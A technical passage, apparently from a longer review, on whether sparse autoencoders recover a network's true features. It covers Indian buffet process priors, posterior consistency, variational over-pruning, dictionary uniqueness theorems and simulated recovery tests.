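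There is an equivalent "stick-breaking" form, due to Teh and colleagues (2007), which keeps the probabilities πₖ and sorts them from largest to smallest. Start with a stick of length one, keep a random fraction ν₁ of it, then keep a fraction ν₂ of what remains, and so on, so that

πₖ = ν₁ × ν₂ × … × νₖ, with each ν drawn from Beta(α, 1).

The average value of πₖ is (α/(α + 1))ᵏ. With α = 2, the most common feature appears on about 67% of inputs, the tenth on 1.7% and the twentieth on 0.03%. Because the probabilities fall so fast, an algorithm can keep only the first few dozen features with little loss of accuracy. Doshi-Velez and colleagues used this truncation in 2009 for variational inference, which replaces the exact posterior with a simpler distribution and adjusts it to fit. Griffiths and Ghahramani report that this method was more efficient than random sampling when the data had many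 dimensions.

### How many features the prior allows for

The expected number of features in use across N inputs is the sum of the new features each input is expected to add, α(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N). This equals α times the harmonic number H(N), which grows like the logarithm of N. With α = 5, the expected total is about 37 for 1,000 inputs and 72 for a million, so it less than doubles with a thousand times as much data.

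This is far too few for some data. The 10,000 coloured shapes from earlier have two features each, so α = 2 and the expected total is about 20. The parts dictionary needs 200, so the data must outweigh the prior. Similarly, the GPT-2 dictionary with an L0 of 65 had 25,000 latents, but α = 65 gives an expected total of only about 1,400 for a billion tokens.

This happens because α sets both the number of features per input and the total. Griffiths and Ghahramani describe a two-parameter version that separates them. Customer n takes an old dish with probability m/(β + n − 1) and tries a Poisson(αβ/(β + n − 1)) number of new ones. Each input still has α features on average, but the total can range from α, when all inputs share the same features, to Nα, when they share none. For the coloured shapes, β of about 15 brings the expected total close to 200. Teh and Görür found a further variant in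 which feature frequencies follow a power law, with a few common features and very many rare ones. Griffiths and Ghahramani suggest it for language, where power laws are common. By contrast, *The convergent Indian buffet process* (Ohn, 2022) proposes a prior under which the expected total levels off at a finite value however much data arrives.

The IBP also allows for features that only one input has. The expected number of features that exactly m inputs have is α/m, whatever the size of the dataset. With α = 5, the expected number is five for features that one input has and 2.5 for features that two inputs have, whether the dataset contains a thousand inputs or a million. The prior therefore allows for a small number of memorised latents.

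Even when the expected total is low, the prior can favour whole items over parts. Griffiths and Ghahramani give a formula for the probability of a table Z, ignoring the order of its columns. With α = 2 and each coloured shape appearing once, specifying the table of whole items takes 12.3 bits per input, against 16.2 for the table of parts, so the item table is far more probable. This is because there is only one way to give each input its own feature, but an enormous number of ways to divide 200 shared features among 10,000 inputs, and the prior spreads its probability over all of them.

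The prior on the dictionary columns favors the parts dictionary. Averaging over a column's possible values incurs a penalty, as in ARD, and the penalty is far larger for 10,000 columns than for 200. Description length per input left this penalty out. If the noise in each dimension is as large as a typical entry in a part's column, the parts dictionary gains about 0.73 bits per input for each dimension of the activation vector. It therefore has the higher posterior probability whenever the vector has six or more dimensions, and real activation vectors have hundreds.

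### How a latent switches off

Fitting the model means finding which tables Z are probable given the data. Griffiths and Ghahramani use Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly redraws one entry at a time while holding the rest fixed. For a latent that m other inputs use, the odds that input i uses it are

m/(N − m) × (probability of the data if it does) / (probability of the data if it does not).

Suppose there are 1,000 inputs. If 100 others use the latent, it must make the data nine times as probable for the odds to be even. If ten others use it, the factor is 99, and if only one does, it is 999. Some inputs therefore stop using a latent that improves the fit only slightly, which makes the rest more likely to stop too. Zhang gives the matching update for π, the latent's overall probability of use. Its mean is n/(N + 1) after n of N inputs have used the latent, so it falls towards zero as inputs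 stop using it. When no other input uses the latent, the algorithm deletes its column. It then draws possible new latents for the current input, and their number has a prior mean of α/N.

In the IBP, a latent disappears because it improves the fit too little to overcome the prior odds, and each pass through the data can introduce replacements. By contrast, the ordinary SAE loss cannot revive a dead latent, even if a slightly different direction would be very useful, so a latent's death is weak evidence about whether another latent was needed to fit the data.

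The distinction is less clear in practice because a sampler can be slow to find useful replacements. In *Nonparametric Bayesian Sparse Factor Models with Application to Gene Expression Modeling*, Knowles and Ghahramani's (2011) sampler needed about 5,000 passes to reach a stable number of latents when it proposed new ones at the rate the prior implies. Adding a 10% chance of proposing exactly one new latent cut this to about 1,500. Until the number stabilizes, a latent may be missing only because the sampler has not yet tried it.

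### What these models recovered

Griffiths and Ghahramani first tested the IBP on 100 generated images of 6 × 6 pixels. They made each image by adding up four fixed patterns, each present with probability 0.5, and then adding noise half as strong as the patterns. The sampler started with one latent and soon settled on four. After 200 passes, the latents matched the patterns, and each was active in nearly the same images as its pattern.

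They then took 100 photographs with a cheap webcam. Each scene contained up to four objects in fixed positions: a $20 bill, a Klein bottle, a prehistoric handaxe and a mobile phone. They reduced each photograph to 100 numbers, from which the sampler inferred about seven latents. The four most frequent latents perfectly indicated which objects were present, although three of them were active when their object was absent. The three rarer latents captured slight differences in position that came from placing the objects by hand.

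The model inferred seven latents where the experimenters had planned four features, but the extra three described real small movements that the experimenters had not listed as features. A count can only be wrong relative to some list of true features. The latents that marked an absence encode the images correctly, but someone looking for a "handaxe" latent would find one that was active on every photograph without a handaxe. Griffiths and Ghahramani say they built the dataset to avoid most of the difficulties of computer vision. Each feature was also present in about half of the images, and there were far fewer features than dimensions, whereas features in a language model may be rare and outnumber the dimensions.

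Knowles and Ghahramani set a harder test using gene expression, a measure of how active each gene is in a sample. Their model explains the measurements as a sum of hidden factors, such as proteins that regulate many genes. The IBP and a spike-and-slab prior control which genes each factor affects, so sparsity applies to the dictionary's columns, not to the code for each sample. To avoid favouring their own prior, they took the pattern of connections between 16 factors and 100 genes from published knowledge of the bacterium *E. coli*. They generated ten datasets of 100 samples with random connection strengths and a signal-to-noise ratio of 10.

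With α fixed at 1, the model inferred 16.1 factors on average (standard deviation 1.46). The expected number under the prior was only about five, so the data outweighed the prior. When the model also learned α, the average rose to 18.3 (standard deviation 2.0). In a similar experiment where every connection had the same strength, the sampler always found at least 16 factors but sometimes added spurious ones that fitted noise.

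Knowles and Ghahramani found that ordinary factor analysis, which has no sparsity prior, was worst at recovering the true connections, and its error grew as they gave it more factors. With 20 factors, the four extra ones fitted noise. Adding an ARD prior removed this overfitting, and the sparse models did better still. The error measure compares each true factor with its closest match and ignores any leftover factors, so they also checked the number of factors.

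They also fitted three real datasets, hiding 10% of the measurements and testing how well each model predicted them. For 100 *E. coli* genes at 24 points in time, five factors seemed sensible by this measure and the IBP model inferred a median of four, though sparsity did not improve prediction. For 226 genes in 251 breast cancer patients, ordinary factor analysis clearly overfitted as the number of factors rose from 20 to 40. ARD prevented this, and the IBP model predicted about as well as the best fixed-size sparse model without anyone having to choose the size. For 12,557 genes in 171 people in a prostate cancer study, about ten factors predicted best. The IBP model inferred a median of 12 and beat both finite models at every size tried. These results are good evidence that the prior limits overfitting, since the test used hidden data. They don't show that each factor is a real biological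 cause, because nobody knew the true factors.

The posterior can also show that several feature sets fit the data. Navarro and Griffiths (2007) used the IBP to infer features from people's judgements of how similar the digits 0 to 9 are. Earlier methods, which looked for a single best set of features, had found a feature for odd numbers but not for even numbers. The IBP model found feature sets that included both. An SAE returns one dictionary per training run, so finding alternatives requires training it again.

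### Whether the posterior finds the right number

Statisticians call a method consistent if the posterior probability of the true number of features goes to one as the amount of data grows without limit. The best-known results on consistency concern Dirichlet process mixtures, which put each item in exactly one cluster instead of giving it several features. Their prior resembles the buffet. Item n joins a cluster with m members with probability proportional to m, and starts a new one with probability proportional to α.

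Miller and Harrison (2013), in *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, studied about the easiest case possible, in which the data came from a single Gaussian distribution and the model assumed Gaussian clusters with the correct variance. As the amount of data grew, the posterior probability that there was only one cluster went to zero.

A rough calculation shows why, by comparing the correct answer, which keeps all N items together, with one that splits off a single item. The prior makes each such split about α/N times as probable as no split, but there are N items to choose from, so together the splits are about α times as probable. The data don't rule these splits out, because the likelihood ratio between a separate cluster and the shared one averages one across items drawn from the true distribution. The odds of a stray one-item cluster therefore stay near α, however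 large N is. Splitting off two items adds roughly α/2 to the odds, splitting off three adds α/3, and this sum grows without limit.

In a companion paper, *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (2013), Miller and Harrison proved that the posterior also fails to settle on the true number of clusters for a wide range of cluster shapes and a more general family of priors. They accept that such mixtures may still estimate the data's overall distribution well, since a few stray clusters hardly affect it. *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) notes that their proof treats α as fixed, although Miller and Harrison suspected that learning α would not help.

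One remedy is to assume a finite number of clusters and put a prior on that number. Nobile proved in 1994 that this method is consistent if the assumed cluster shape is right and different mixtures give different distributions. But Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, proved that even a slight error in the assumed shape makes it inconsistent. As the data grow, the posterior probability of any given number goes to zero, because the model keeps adding clusters to correct the shape. This result matters for feature dictionaries too, since features are unlikely to be exactly straight directions with exactly Gaussian noise. Held-out error would not reveal latents added to correct the model's form, because they would improve prediction on new inputs.

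Results on feature models are rarer. Elvira, Chainais and Dobigeon (2017), in *Bayesian nonparametric Principal Component Analysis*, studied a model that uses the IBP to choose among perpendicular directions, of which there can be at most D in D dimensions. They proved that, with α fixed, the posterior probability of any number of directions below D does not converge to one as the data grow, because some probability remains on D. If the data are pure noise, the posterior probability of zero directions, the correct answer, goes to zero. As with the stray clusters, this may happen because the prior continues to allow for features that only one or two data points use.

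The problem seemed to disappear when Elvira and colleagues let the model learn α. They simulated data with 4, 5 and 6 true directions in 16, 25 and 36 dimensions. The most probable number was correct from 100 inputs onwards in the smallest case, from about 500 in the middle one and from about 1,000 in the largest. The estimate of α fell as the data grew, which offset the logarithmic growth in the expected total. This is encouraging, but it is evidence from simulations, not a proof, and learning α had made the count slightly worse in Knowles and Ghahramani's gene data. Elvira and colleagues' model also missed directions whose signal was weaker than the noise, reporting two directions when only two of 16 were stronger than the noise.

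Other proofs are more positive, but they address a different question. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Posterior Contraction Rate of Sparse Latent Feature Models with Application to Proteomics*, showed that under a mild sparsity condition the posterior on the whole table Z converges to the true one. *Posterior Contraction Rates of the Phylogenetic Indian Buffet Processes* (2013) proves a similar result for ZZᵀ, which counts the features each pair of inputs shares. An extra latent used by only one input changes a single entry of that table by one, so the posterior can be nearly right about which inputs share features but wrong about the number of latents.

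The second proof also requires nK²/p to approach zero, where n is the number of inputs, K the number of true features and p the number of measurements per input. Each input must therefore have many more measurements than there are inputs. This can happen in genetics, with thousands of genes and a few hundred patients. The guarantee does not cover SAEs, which have perhaps billions of tokens and only a few thousand dimensions. Elvira and colleagues' setting is closer to that of SAEs because the dimension stays fixed as the data grow, but its directions are perpendicular, which rules out superposition.

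### Over-pruning

These proofs concern the exact posterior, which is usually too expensive to compute for large models. Variational inference chooses an approximate distribution q over the unknowns by maximising

(average log-likelihood under q) − KL(q, prior).

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) term measures how far q has moved from the prior. For a weight with a standard Gaussian prior, if q has mean μ and variance s², the term equals ½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²). This is about 2.3 for a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and zero if q stays at the prior. The common "mean-field" version also treats every weight as independent, so it cannot represent that "either of these two units could do this job".

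Variational Bayesian neural networks can switch off units that the model should keep. A hidden unit whose incoming weights stay at the prior responds randomly to the input, which would add noise to the output. Concentrating its outgoing weights around zero silences it, and this incurs a smaller penalty than learning all its incoming weights. Trippe and Turner (2018), in *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, called this over-pruning. They found that it got worse as they added more units than the network needed, and that simpler models that did not allow pruning often performed better. This should not happen with a correctly fitted prior, since the spare units would do no harm.

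Later proofs support the view that the approximation is at fault. *Wide Mean-Field Variational Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (2021) shows that as the number of hidden units grows, the KL term pulls every outgoing weight towards zero, until the network's average prediction no longer depends on the data. The exact posterior does not do this. *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (2026) proves an extreme form for linear networks with one hidden layer. Under a simplifying assumption about the inputs, at most one hidden unit moves away from its prior mean in any optimal solution. The proof relies on the fit depending only on the sum of the units' contributions. One unit can supply that whole sum and represent any function the network can, so pruning the others removes nothing essential. In a nonlinear network, different units can compute different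 functions, so the same pressure can remove useful units.

These results concern networks that predict an output rather than dictionaries. But the variational version of the IBP uses the same kind of approximation, so if only a few latents survive, that may reflect the approximation as much as the data. One way to check is to compare the number of surviving latents with the number a sampler finds on the same small dataset.

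### Variational sparse autoencoders

The variational autoencoder (VAE) brings the same objective to autoencoders. Its encoder gives a mean and a variance for each latent instead of a single strength, and the decoder receives a random sample from the resulting distribution. Training balances reconstruction error against a KL penalty for moving each latent's distribution away from a standard Gaussian prior. If a latent reduces reconstruction error by less than it adds to the penalty, its distribution returns to the prior on every input, and the decoder learns to ignore it. Like ARD, this limits how many latents are used across all inputs.

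A VAE can be a poor way to find rare features. In the linear case, it keeps a latent only if the data's variance along that latent's direction exceeds σ², the noise variance that the decoder assumes. A feature with strength 1 on 1% of inputs has a variance of only about 0.01, so the VAE drops it when σ² is 0.02, even though the feature is very clear whenever it occurs. JumpReLU's penalty would keep a strong enough feature, however rare.

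*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (ICML 2025) proposes a hybrid of an SAE and a VAE. Its encoder is random, as in a VAE, but has a gate that controls which latents are active. The paper proves that the best solutions recover certain data in which different groups of inputs lie on different low-dimensional surfaces and so need different latents. On images and language-model activations, it reports sparser codes than SAEs and VAEs of the same capacity, without worse reconstruction. It also reports more accurate estimates of each surface's dimension. The random encoder smooths out some poor solutions where training can get stuck, and the design has fewer settings to tune.

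These gains are in sparsity and reconstruction, which an SAE already optimises and which absorption can also improve. The proof is about recovering the surfaces on which the data lie, and many dictionaries can describe the same surface. For example, any two directions that span a plane describe it equally well, so finding the plane does not identify which two the network uses.

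## When a sparse dictionary is provably unique

If one of the network's directions lies in two different planes, it must run along the line where they meet. Proofs that a sparse dictionary is unique rest on this idea. They support an argument that a trained dictionary recovers the network's features, which has four premises:

1. Every activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a fixed list.
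2. The directions are well separated, so different sparse sums give different vectors.
3. The features occur in many combinations and at many strengths.
4. Training finds a dictionary close to the best possible one.

Several versions of the proof correctly derive the dictionary's uniqueness from these premises. The premises are more doubtful, because real data may not vary as richly as the proofs require and an SAE's encoder is too simple to find the codes the proofs assume.

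### The classical result

*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) assumes data of the form y = Aa, where A has m columns and each code a has at most k nonzero entries. It also assumes the spark condition, which is that no two different codes of this kind give the same y. This condition holds when every set of 2k columns of A is linearly independent.

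With enough samples, any other dictionary of m columns that reproduces the data with k-sparse codes provably has the same columns as A, apart from order and scale. This holds for any training method that finds such a dictionary, so the columns do not depend on the choice of penalty or random seed.

Having k + 1 random samples for every possible set of k active features is sufficient for uniqueness. With 200 features and two active at a time, that is 3 × 19,900 = 59,700 samples. With 25,000 features and 65 active, as in the GPT-2 dictionary mentioned earlier, the number is more than 10¹⁹⁶. Hillar and Sommer note that computer experiments have needed fewer samples than their bounds. They leave open whether training converges to the right answer.

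A dictionary can be unique without looking meaningful. In one example, image patches are randomly compressed before a dictionary is fitted to them. The learned columns look like noise, but the codes still track the edges in the original patches.

### The unique efficient dictionary

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, compare dictionaries that differ in width and sparsity. Their (m, k, γ)-dictionary consists of m directions of length one, which form the columns of B, and a rule that gives each input at most k positive strengths. The directions must satisfy

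‖Bv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for every list v with at most 2k nonzero entries, where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. This is a stronger form of the spark condition. If two sparse codes differ by 1, the vectors they produce must differ by at least γ. For a pair of directions 60 degrees apart, γ can be at most 0.71, and for a pair 10 degrees apart, at most 0.12.

Peng and colleagues assume that the network's own features form such a dictionary, with M directions and at most K features active on each input, and that this dictionary reproduces the activations exactly. They also assume *K-richness*, which means that for every set of K features, the lists of their strengths on inputs where no other feature is active do not all fit inside a finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces. When K is 2, for example, no finite number of straight lines through zero contains all the points in a plot of one feature's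 strength against the other's on those inputs. Every combination of K features therefore has to occur.

Their Theorem 1 has three parts:

- No exact dictionary can have fewer than K latents active per input, however wide it is.
- An exact dictionary with fewer than M latents must use at least 2K of them on some input.
- An exact dictionary with M latents and at most K active is the true one, apart from the order of its latents.

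The theorem does not cover dictionaries that are at least as wide as the true one and less sparse.

The proof starts with any K features. A competing dictionary reconstructs each combination of their strengths using some set of k latents. There are finitely many such sets, and the combinations that each set can reconstruct form a subspace. Richness means that finitely many subspaces smaller than the full space cannot contain every combination, so a single set must be able to reconstruct them all. The k directions in that set therefore span a space that contains the K feature directions, which is impossible if k is less than K.

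If k equals K, the two spaces are the same. So if two sets of features share only feature i, the corresponding sets of latents share only one latent, which must point along feature i.

The remaining part concerns narrower dictionaries. Peng and colleagues link each feature to the latents that rebuild its direction, and assume that k is less than 2K. Any group of up to 2K features is then linked to at least as many latents as it has members, because the feature directions are independent. Any group of up to K features is linked to at most 2K − 1 latents, because one set of k latents rebuilds the whole group. They show that these two facts together imply that a group of any size is linked to at least as many latents as it has members. By Hall's marriage theorem, each feature can then be paired with a different latent, so the dictionary needs at least M latents.

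A related theorem implies that, for almost every choice of feature directions in 768 dimensions, an exact dictionary 20% narrower than the true one needs at least 155 active latents on some inputs. Peng and colleagues proved restricted versions of their results themselves and used AI to prove the final statements. They published versions checked with Lean, a program for verifying proofs.

### Coloured shapes and richness

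The earlier example of coloured shapes seems to contradict Theorem 1. The item dictionary is exact with one active latent per input, while the true dictionary of parts needs two. If the directions for the parts are perpendicular, the item dictionary also satisfies the separation condition, with γ of about 0.7.

The theorem doesn't apply because the data are not rich. Each colour and each shape has one fixed strength, so a plot of purple against star has a single point, which lies on one line. Two colours never appear together, so a plot of red against blue has no points.

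Fixed strengths do not even determine the directions of the parts. We could add any vector w to every colour and subtract it from every shape, and each sum would stay the same:

(colour + w) + (shape − w) = colour + shape.

The latents in the altered dictionary are active on the right inputs but point in the wrong directions.

Now suppose the strengths of purple and star, s and t, vary independently between 0 and 1. The activation vectors for purple stars then fill a region of a plane. A latent for whole purple stars can produce only multiples of its own direction, which form a line. Finitely many lines cannot cover the region, so no finite dictionary with one active latent per input can be exact. If s and t always stayed in the same proportion, every purple star would lie on one line, and a single purple-star latent would still be exact.

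With two active latents, one pair of latents must span the purple-star plane and another pair the purple-circle plane. These planes meet only along the purple direction, so the two pairs share one latent, which points in that direction. Theorem 1 still does not formally apply because two colours never occur together, but pairs of one colour and one shape are enough for this part of the proof.

The argument depends on exact reconstruction. If s and t are uniformly distributed, a single latent for purple stars leaves 12.5% of their mean squared length unexplained. Ten latents, each for a different ratio of purple to star, reduce this to about 0.2%. A penalty that allows a small error in exchange for a lower L0 could therefore favour a very wide item dictionary.

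### The recovery principle

A real SAE probably has fewer latents than the network has features, and its reconstruction is never exact. Theorem 2, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, covers this case. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all features except the m most common. Suppose a dictionary has m latents, at most K of them active per input, and a mean squared error within a constant factor C₀ of the lowest possible. It then recovers every feature for which

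pᵢ ≥ C × T(m).

A latent recovers a feature when its direction has a cosine similarity with the feature above a chosen level and its activity predicts the feature with an F1 above the same level. C does not depend on m or M. As the dictionary gets wider, T(m) shrinks, so the guarantee covers more of the most common features and keeps the ones it already covered.

The theorem replaces K-richness with conditions on the training data. Exactly K features must be active on every input. Whenever one feature is active, any other given feature must be absent with probability at least ρ. The strengths of the active features must spread over the whole range from 0 to 1.

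Peng and colleagues compare the result to choosing a small vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might invent one word for the pair. To describe a tree by itself, they would need that word and a second one meaning "without the sidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" make the vocabulary no larger and give shorter descriptions.

The proof begins with a dictionary of the m most common features, whose error is at most K × T(m). The learned dictionary's error is at most C₀ times this. If feature i is common enough relative to that bound, the learned dictionary must accurately reconstruct most of the combinations that contain it. The hard part is to show that a single set of K latents reconstructs each combination, since different latents might cover different regions of the same space. Because the directions are well separated, nearby activation vectors have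 similar codes, so a latent that is strongly active at one point remains active around it. Applying this to smaller and smaller regions determines the K latents one at a time. The combinations that contain feature i share only that feature, so their sets of latents share only one latent.

This limits hedging, in which latents in a narrow dictionary can tilt towards features that have no latent of their own. The tilt becomes negligible once those features are rare enough.

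The guarantee is fairly weak, however, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^(−1.5), the number of features covered grows as the cube root of m, so making the dictionary a thousand times wider extends the guarantee to only ten times as many. Even with two active features per input, the value of C in the proof exceeds 10²¹, so the features left out would have to appear on fewer than one input in 10²¹. In simulations, Peng and colleagues report that SAEs recover far more features than the theorem guarantees. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect SAEs to learn common features first, but it doesn't provide a usable estimate of how many a particular SAE has found. It also requires the limit on active latents to equal K, and nobody knows K for a real network.

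### Parents and children

A specific feature such as "the word short" is never active without the general feature "starts with S", which breaks one of the conditions of Theorem 2. Theorem 3 covers a simple hierarchy in which each family has one parent feature and two children. Several families are active on each input, and each active family contributes its parent and exactly one child. A dictionary with m latents then recovers all three features of a family if that family is common enough compared with the families outside the m/3 most common.

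Recovery here concerns when the latents are active, not their directions. If the parent has direction P and strength p, and the child has direction Q and strength q, then for any positive λ

pP + qQ = (p + λq)P + q(Q − λP).

Both sides use two latents that are active on the same inputs, so we cannot tell from the data whether the child's latent points along Q or Q − λP.

Absorption changes the child's direction the other way, to Q + λP. The parent's latent then needs a strength of p − λq, which is negative when the child is much stronger than the parent. Latents cannot have negative strengths, so absorption cannot reconstruct such inputs exactly, and Theorem 3 assumes that they occur. In the earlier example, S and "short" always had strength 1, so absorption gave an exact reconstruction. The theorem is therefore compatible with the earlier proof that L1 favours absorption.

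Peng and colleagues predict that a parent feature can disappear as a dictionary grows and return when it grows further. With two latents for "pet", "cat" and "dog", the dictionary learns "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog". With three, the parent and both children can each have their own latent. Feature splitting, as in the base64 example, would then be only a middle stage.

The two merged latents already reconstruct the input exactly if all the strengths are fixed. A third latent reduces the error only if the strengths of "pet" and "cat" vary separately and the SAE can have two latents active for the family. Peng and colleagues suggest that splitting may occur mainly because SAEs allow too few active latents, but *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes absorption as a failure that persists when an SAE's width or sparsity changes. Theorem 3 does not settle this disagreement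 because it gives no practical width at which absorption should end.

### Features that always occur together

If two features are always active together, reconstruction alone cannot identify them. When their strengths keep the same ratio, one latent can replace both. When the strengths vary, many pairs of directions in the same plane reconstruct them equally well. Theorem 2 excludes features that are always active together by requiring ρ to be above zero. Features that are rarely active without each other are still a problem, because the C in the proof grows in proportion to 1/ρ when ρ is small. Training text in which the features occur separately more often would help, so the choice of data affects which features an SAE can recover.

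A finite training set also creates ambiguity. When K is at least 2, no finite set of inputs is strictly K-rich, since finitely many points always lie on finitely many lines. A dictionary with one latent per training input can reproduce each of those inputs exactly using a single active latent. A large enough sample rules out alternative dictionaries of limited width, which is why Hillar and Sommer's bound depends on the number of possible sets of latents. Theorem 2 avoids the problem by measuring error over the whole distribution of inputs, so it does not protect against a dictionary that fits its training sample well but new inputs badly.

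### Feature manifolds

Some features may lie along a continuous curve or surface, called a feature manifold, instead of along a single direction. For instance, the days of the year might form a circle. If such a circle is centred on zero and occurs without other features, no dictionary of the kind Peng and colleagues define can reproduce it exactly. For every point v, the circle also contains −v. Adding the codes for these two points would produce zero from at most 2k positive strengths, which the separation condition forbids.

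Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle. Wider SAEs tiled the circle with more latents, each active on a shorter arc, and the loss kept falling slowly as the number of latents grew into the dozens. A latent like this might have a clear description, such as "early March", even though the network has a single circular feature and no separate one for early March.

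Michaud and colleagues then modelled how an SAE would divide N latents among features. If every feature is either present or absent, the best choice is one latent for each of the N most common features, in line with the recovery principle. For manifolds, they assumed that the frequency of the i-th feature falls as i^(−(1+α)) (this α is unrelated to the IBP parameter) and that the loss on a feature with n latents falls as n^(−β). If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), because extra latents reduce the loss more by tiling common manifolds than by representing rare features. In one simulation, a single common manifold took up so many latents that an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

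Michaud and colleagues could not tell whether this happens in real networks, because they did not know how often the features occur or what shapes the manifolds have. When the points in their toy data also varied in distance from zero, the SAEs did not tile the manifold and the loss levelled off early. Their model also assumes that different features occupy perpendicular spaces and that each latent serves only one feature.

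Peng and colleagues argue that ordinary features can produce continuous structure if their activity overlaps. They picked 12 month-related latents from an SAE and recorded how strongly each one activated on all 366 dates. These activations reproduced the continuous arrangement of the dates without using the latents' directions. But latents that tile a circle would overlap in the same way, so the result fits both explanations. Peng and colleagues also chose these latents by exploratory inspection.

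### The limits of the SAE encoder

The uniqueness theorems allow any rule for assigning strengths to latents, but an SAE computes those strengths with one linear map followed by a threshold. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that estimating sparse codes in one step is difficult even when the dictionary is known, and suggests that the usual encoder cannot compute the solutions the theorems cover.

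Before the threshold, an encoder's output for feature i is a weighted sum of the strengths of all the active features, plus an offset. If the strengths vary independently, this output equals the strength of feature i only when feature i has a weight of 1 and every feature that can occur with it has a weight of 0. If all pairs of features sometimes occur together, the encoder's row for feature i must therefore be perpendicular to every other feature's direction. This is possible for all M features only if their directions are linearly independent, which requires M to be at most d, so no such encoder exists in superposition, where M is larger than d. TopK and JumpReLU do not fix this, because they leave the strengths of the active latents unchanged.

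The errors may be small if features interfere little. Shi and colleagues report that a linear map needs a number of dimensions nearly proportional to k² to recover every combination of k active features. Sparse optimisation, which searches for the best code for each input, can succeed with roughly k × ln(n/k) dimensions, where n is the total number of features. For 65 active features out of 25,000, ignoring unknown constants, k² is 4,225 and k × ln(n/k) is about 387. GPT-2's layers have 768 dimensions, which is between these two values.

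This undermines the premise that training finds a nearly optimal dictionary. If the dictionary has room for every feature, the lowest possible error is zero, so an SAE with any encoder error cannot be within a constant factor of it. In a narrower dictionary, the lowest possible error is positive but shrinks with T(m), while interference in the encoder does not necessarily shrink. So the premise is hardest to satisfy when T(m) is small, which is when Theorem 2 covers the most features.

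*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) defines full recovery to mean that the dictionary minimising the SAE's own loss matches the true features, apart from their order and any unused latents. Theorems about the best sparse code do not establish this. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, it is poorly understood whether the dictionaries that SAEs learn are well enough separated for their codes to be unique. Latents that tile a manifold would not be, since neighbouring ones point in nearly the same direction.

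A stronger encoder would bring SAEs closer to the theory, but Bricken and colleagues chose a weak one partly to avoid extracting features that the network cannot access. Solving the sparse coding problem better could therefore produce features that the network does not use.

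## Recovery tests in which the true features are known

Proofs have not established how much the weak encoder matters in practice, and researchers cannot measure it on real networks because nobody has a list of those networks' features to compare with the latents. Researchers therefore train SAEs on simulated activation vectors. They choose the feature directions, decide at random which features are active on each input and how strongly, and add up the results. They train the SAE only on these sums, then compare its latents with the directions they chose. In such tests, SAEs have recovered anything from nearly all of the features to nearly none. The result depends heavily on how crowded the directions are, how often each feature occurs and how many latents may be active at once.

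### Measuring recovery

Researchers measure direction recovery by cosine similarity. They commonly score each feature by its similarity to the closest latent, then count the features that score above a cutoff such as 0.8. This lets one latent count for several features. A stricter score, the mean correlation coefficient, pairs each latent with a different feature so that the total similarity is as high as possible, then averages the similarity across pairs.

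Both scores need comparing with chance. With 500 random latents in 64 dimensions, about 98% of features would by chance have a cosine similarity above 0.3 with at least one latent. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, simulated 500 features in 64 dimensions, labelled 50 of them as causal, and trained ordinary SAEs of eight widths. At cutoffs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, they report that no latent matched any of the 50 features in 24 runs, which seem to be the eight SAEs scored at each cutoff. A few hundred random directions would almost certainly have matched some of these features at 0.3, so the lack of matches may come from the measurement rather than the SAEs.

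Activation recovery asks whether a latent is active on the right inputs. Suppose a feature is active on 100 inputs and its latent is active on 120, of which 80 are correct. Precision, the share of the latent's activations that are correct, is 80/120, or 0.67. Recall, the share of the feature's occurrences that the latent catches, is 0.80. F1 combines them as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

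which is 0.73 here. A latent can do well on one kind of recovery and badly on the other. In the toy example of absorption, the latent for "starts with S" had the right direction but was silent on "short".

### Good reconstruction without recovery

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions. They chose 32 features per dimension because real SAEs often have about 32 latents per dimension, whereas earlier toy studies had typically used about two features per dimension. Features activated independently, with an average of 20 active on each input. All the SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the number of true features and the average number active.

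When every feature was equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 directions. The BatchTopK SAE recovered three at a cutoff of 0.8, and the JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none. Yet these three designs had an explained variance of about 0.67, which many researchers would consider reasonably good.

In a more realistic version, the frequencies ranged from about 6% of inputs to one in 316,000. Explained variance was about 0.71 for all four designs. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

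The frequencies largely explain the second result. In this distribution, the most common 8% of features produce about 55% of all activations, and the most common 43% produce nearly 99%, so an SAE can reconstruct much of the data from a small fraction of the features. TopK's score therefore understates how well it did, because the features it missed hardly ever occur. Peng and colleagues' recovery principle also predicts that SAEs recover common features first.

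This can't explain the first result, where all features were equally common. Crowding matters there. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the closest to a given vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with it. Subtracting the vector's component along that direction removes about 12% of its squared length. After 20 such steps, each using the direction closest to what is left, about 8% of the squared length remains. A dictionary of random directions could therefore reach an explained variance of around 0.92 with an L0 of 20, given a good enough search. An SAE's one-step encoder cannot carry out this search, but an explained variance of 0.67 is clearly no evidence that the directions are right.

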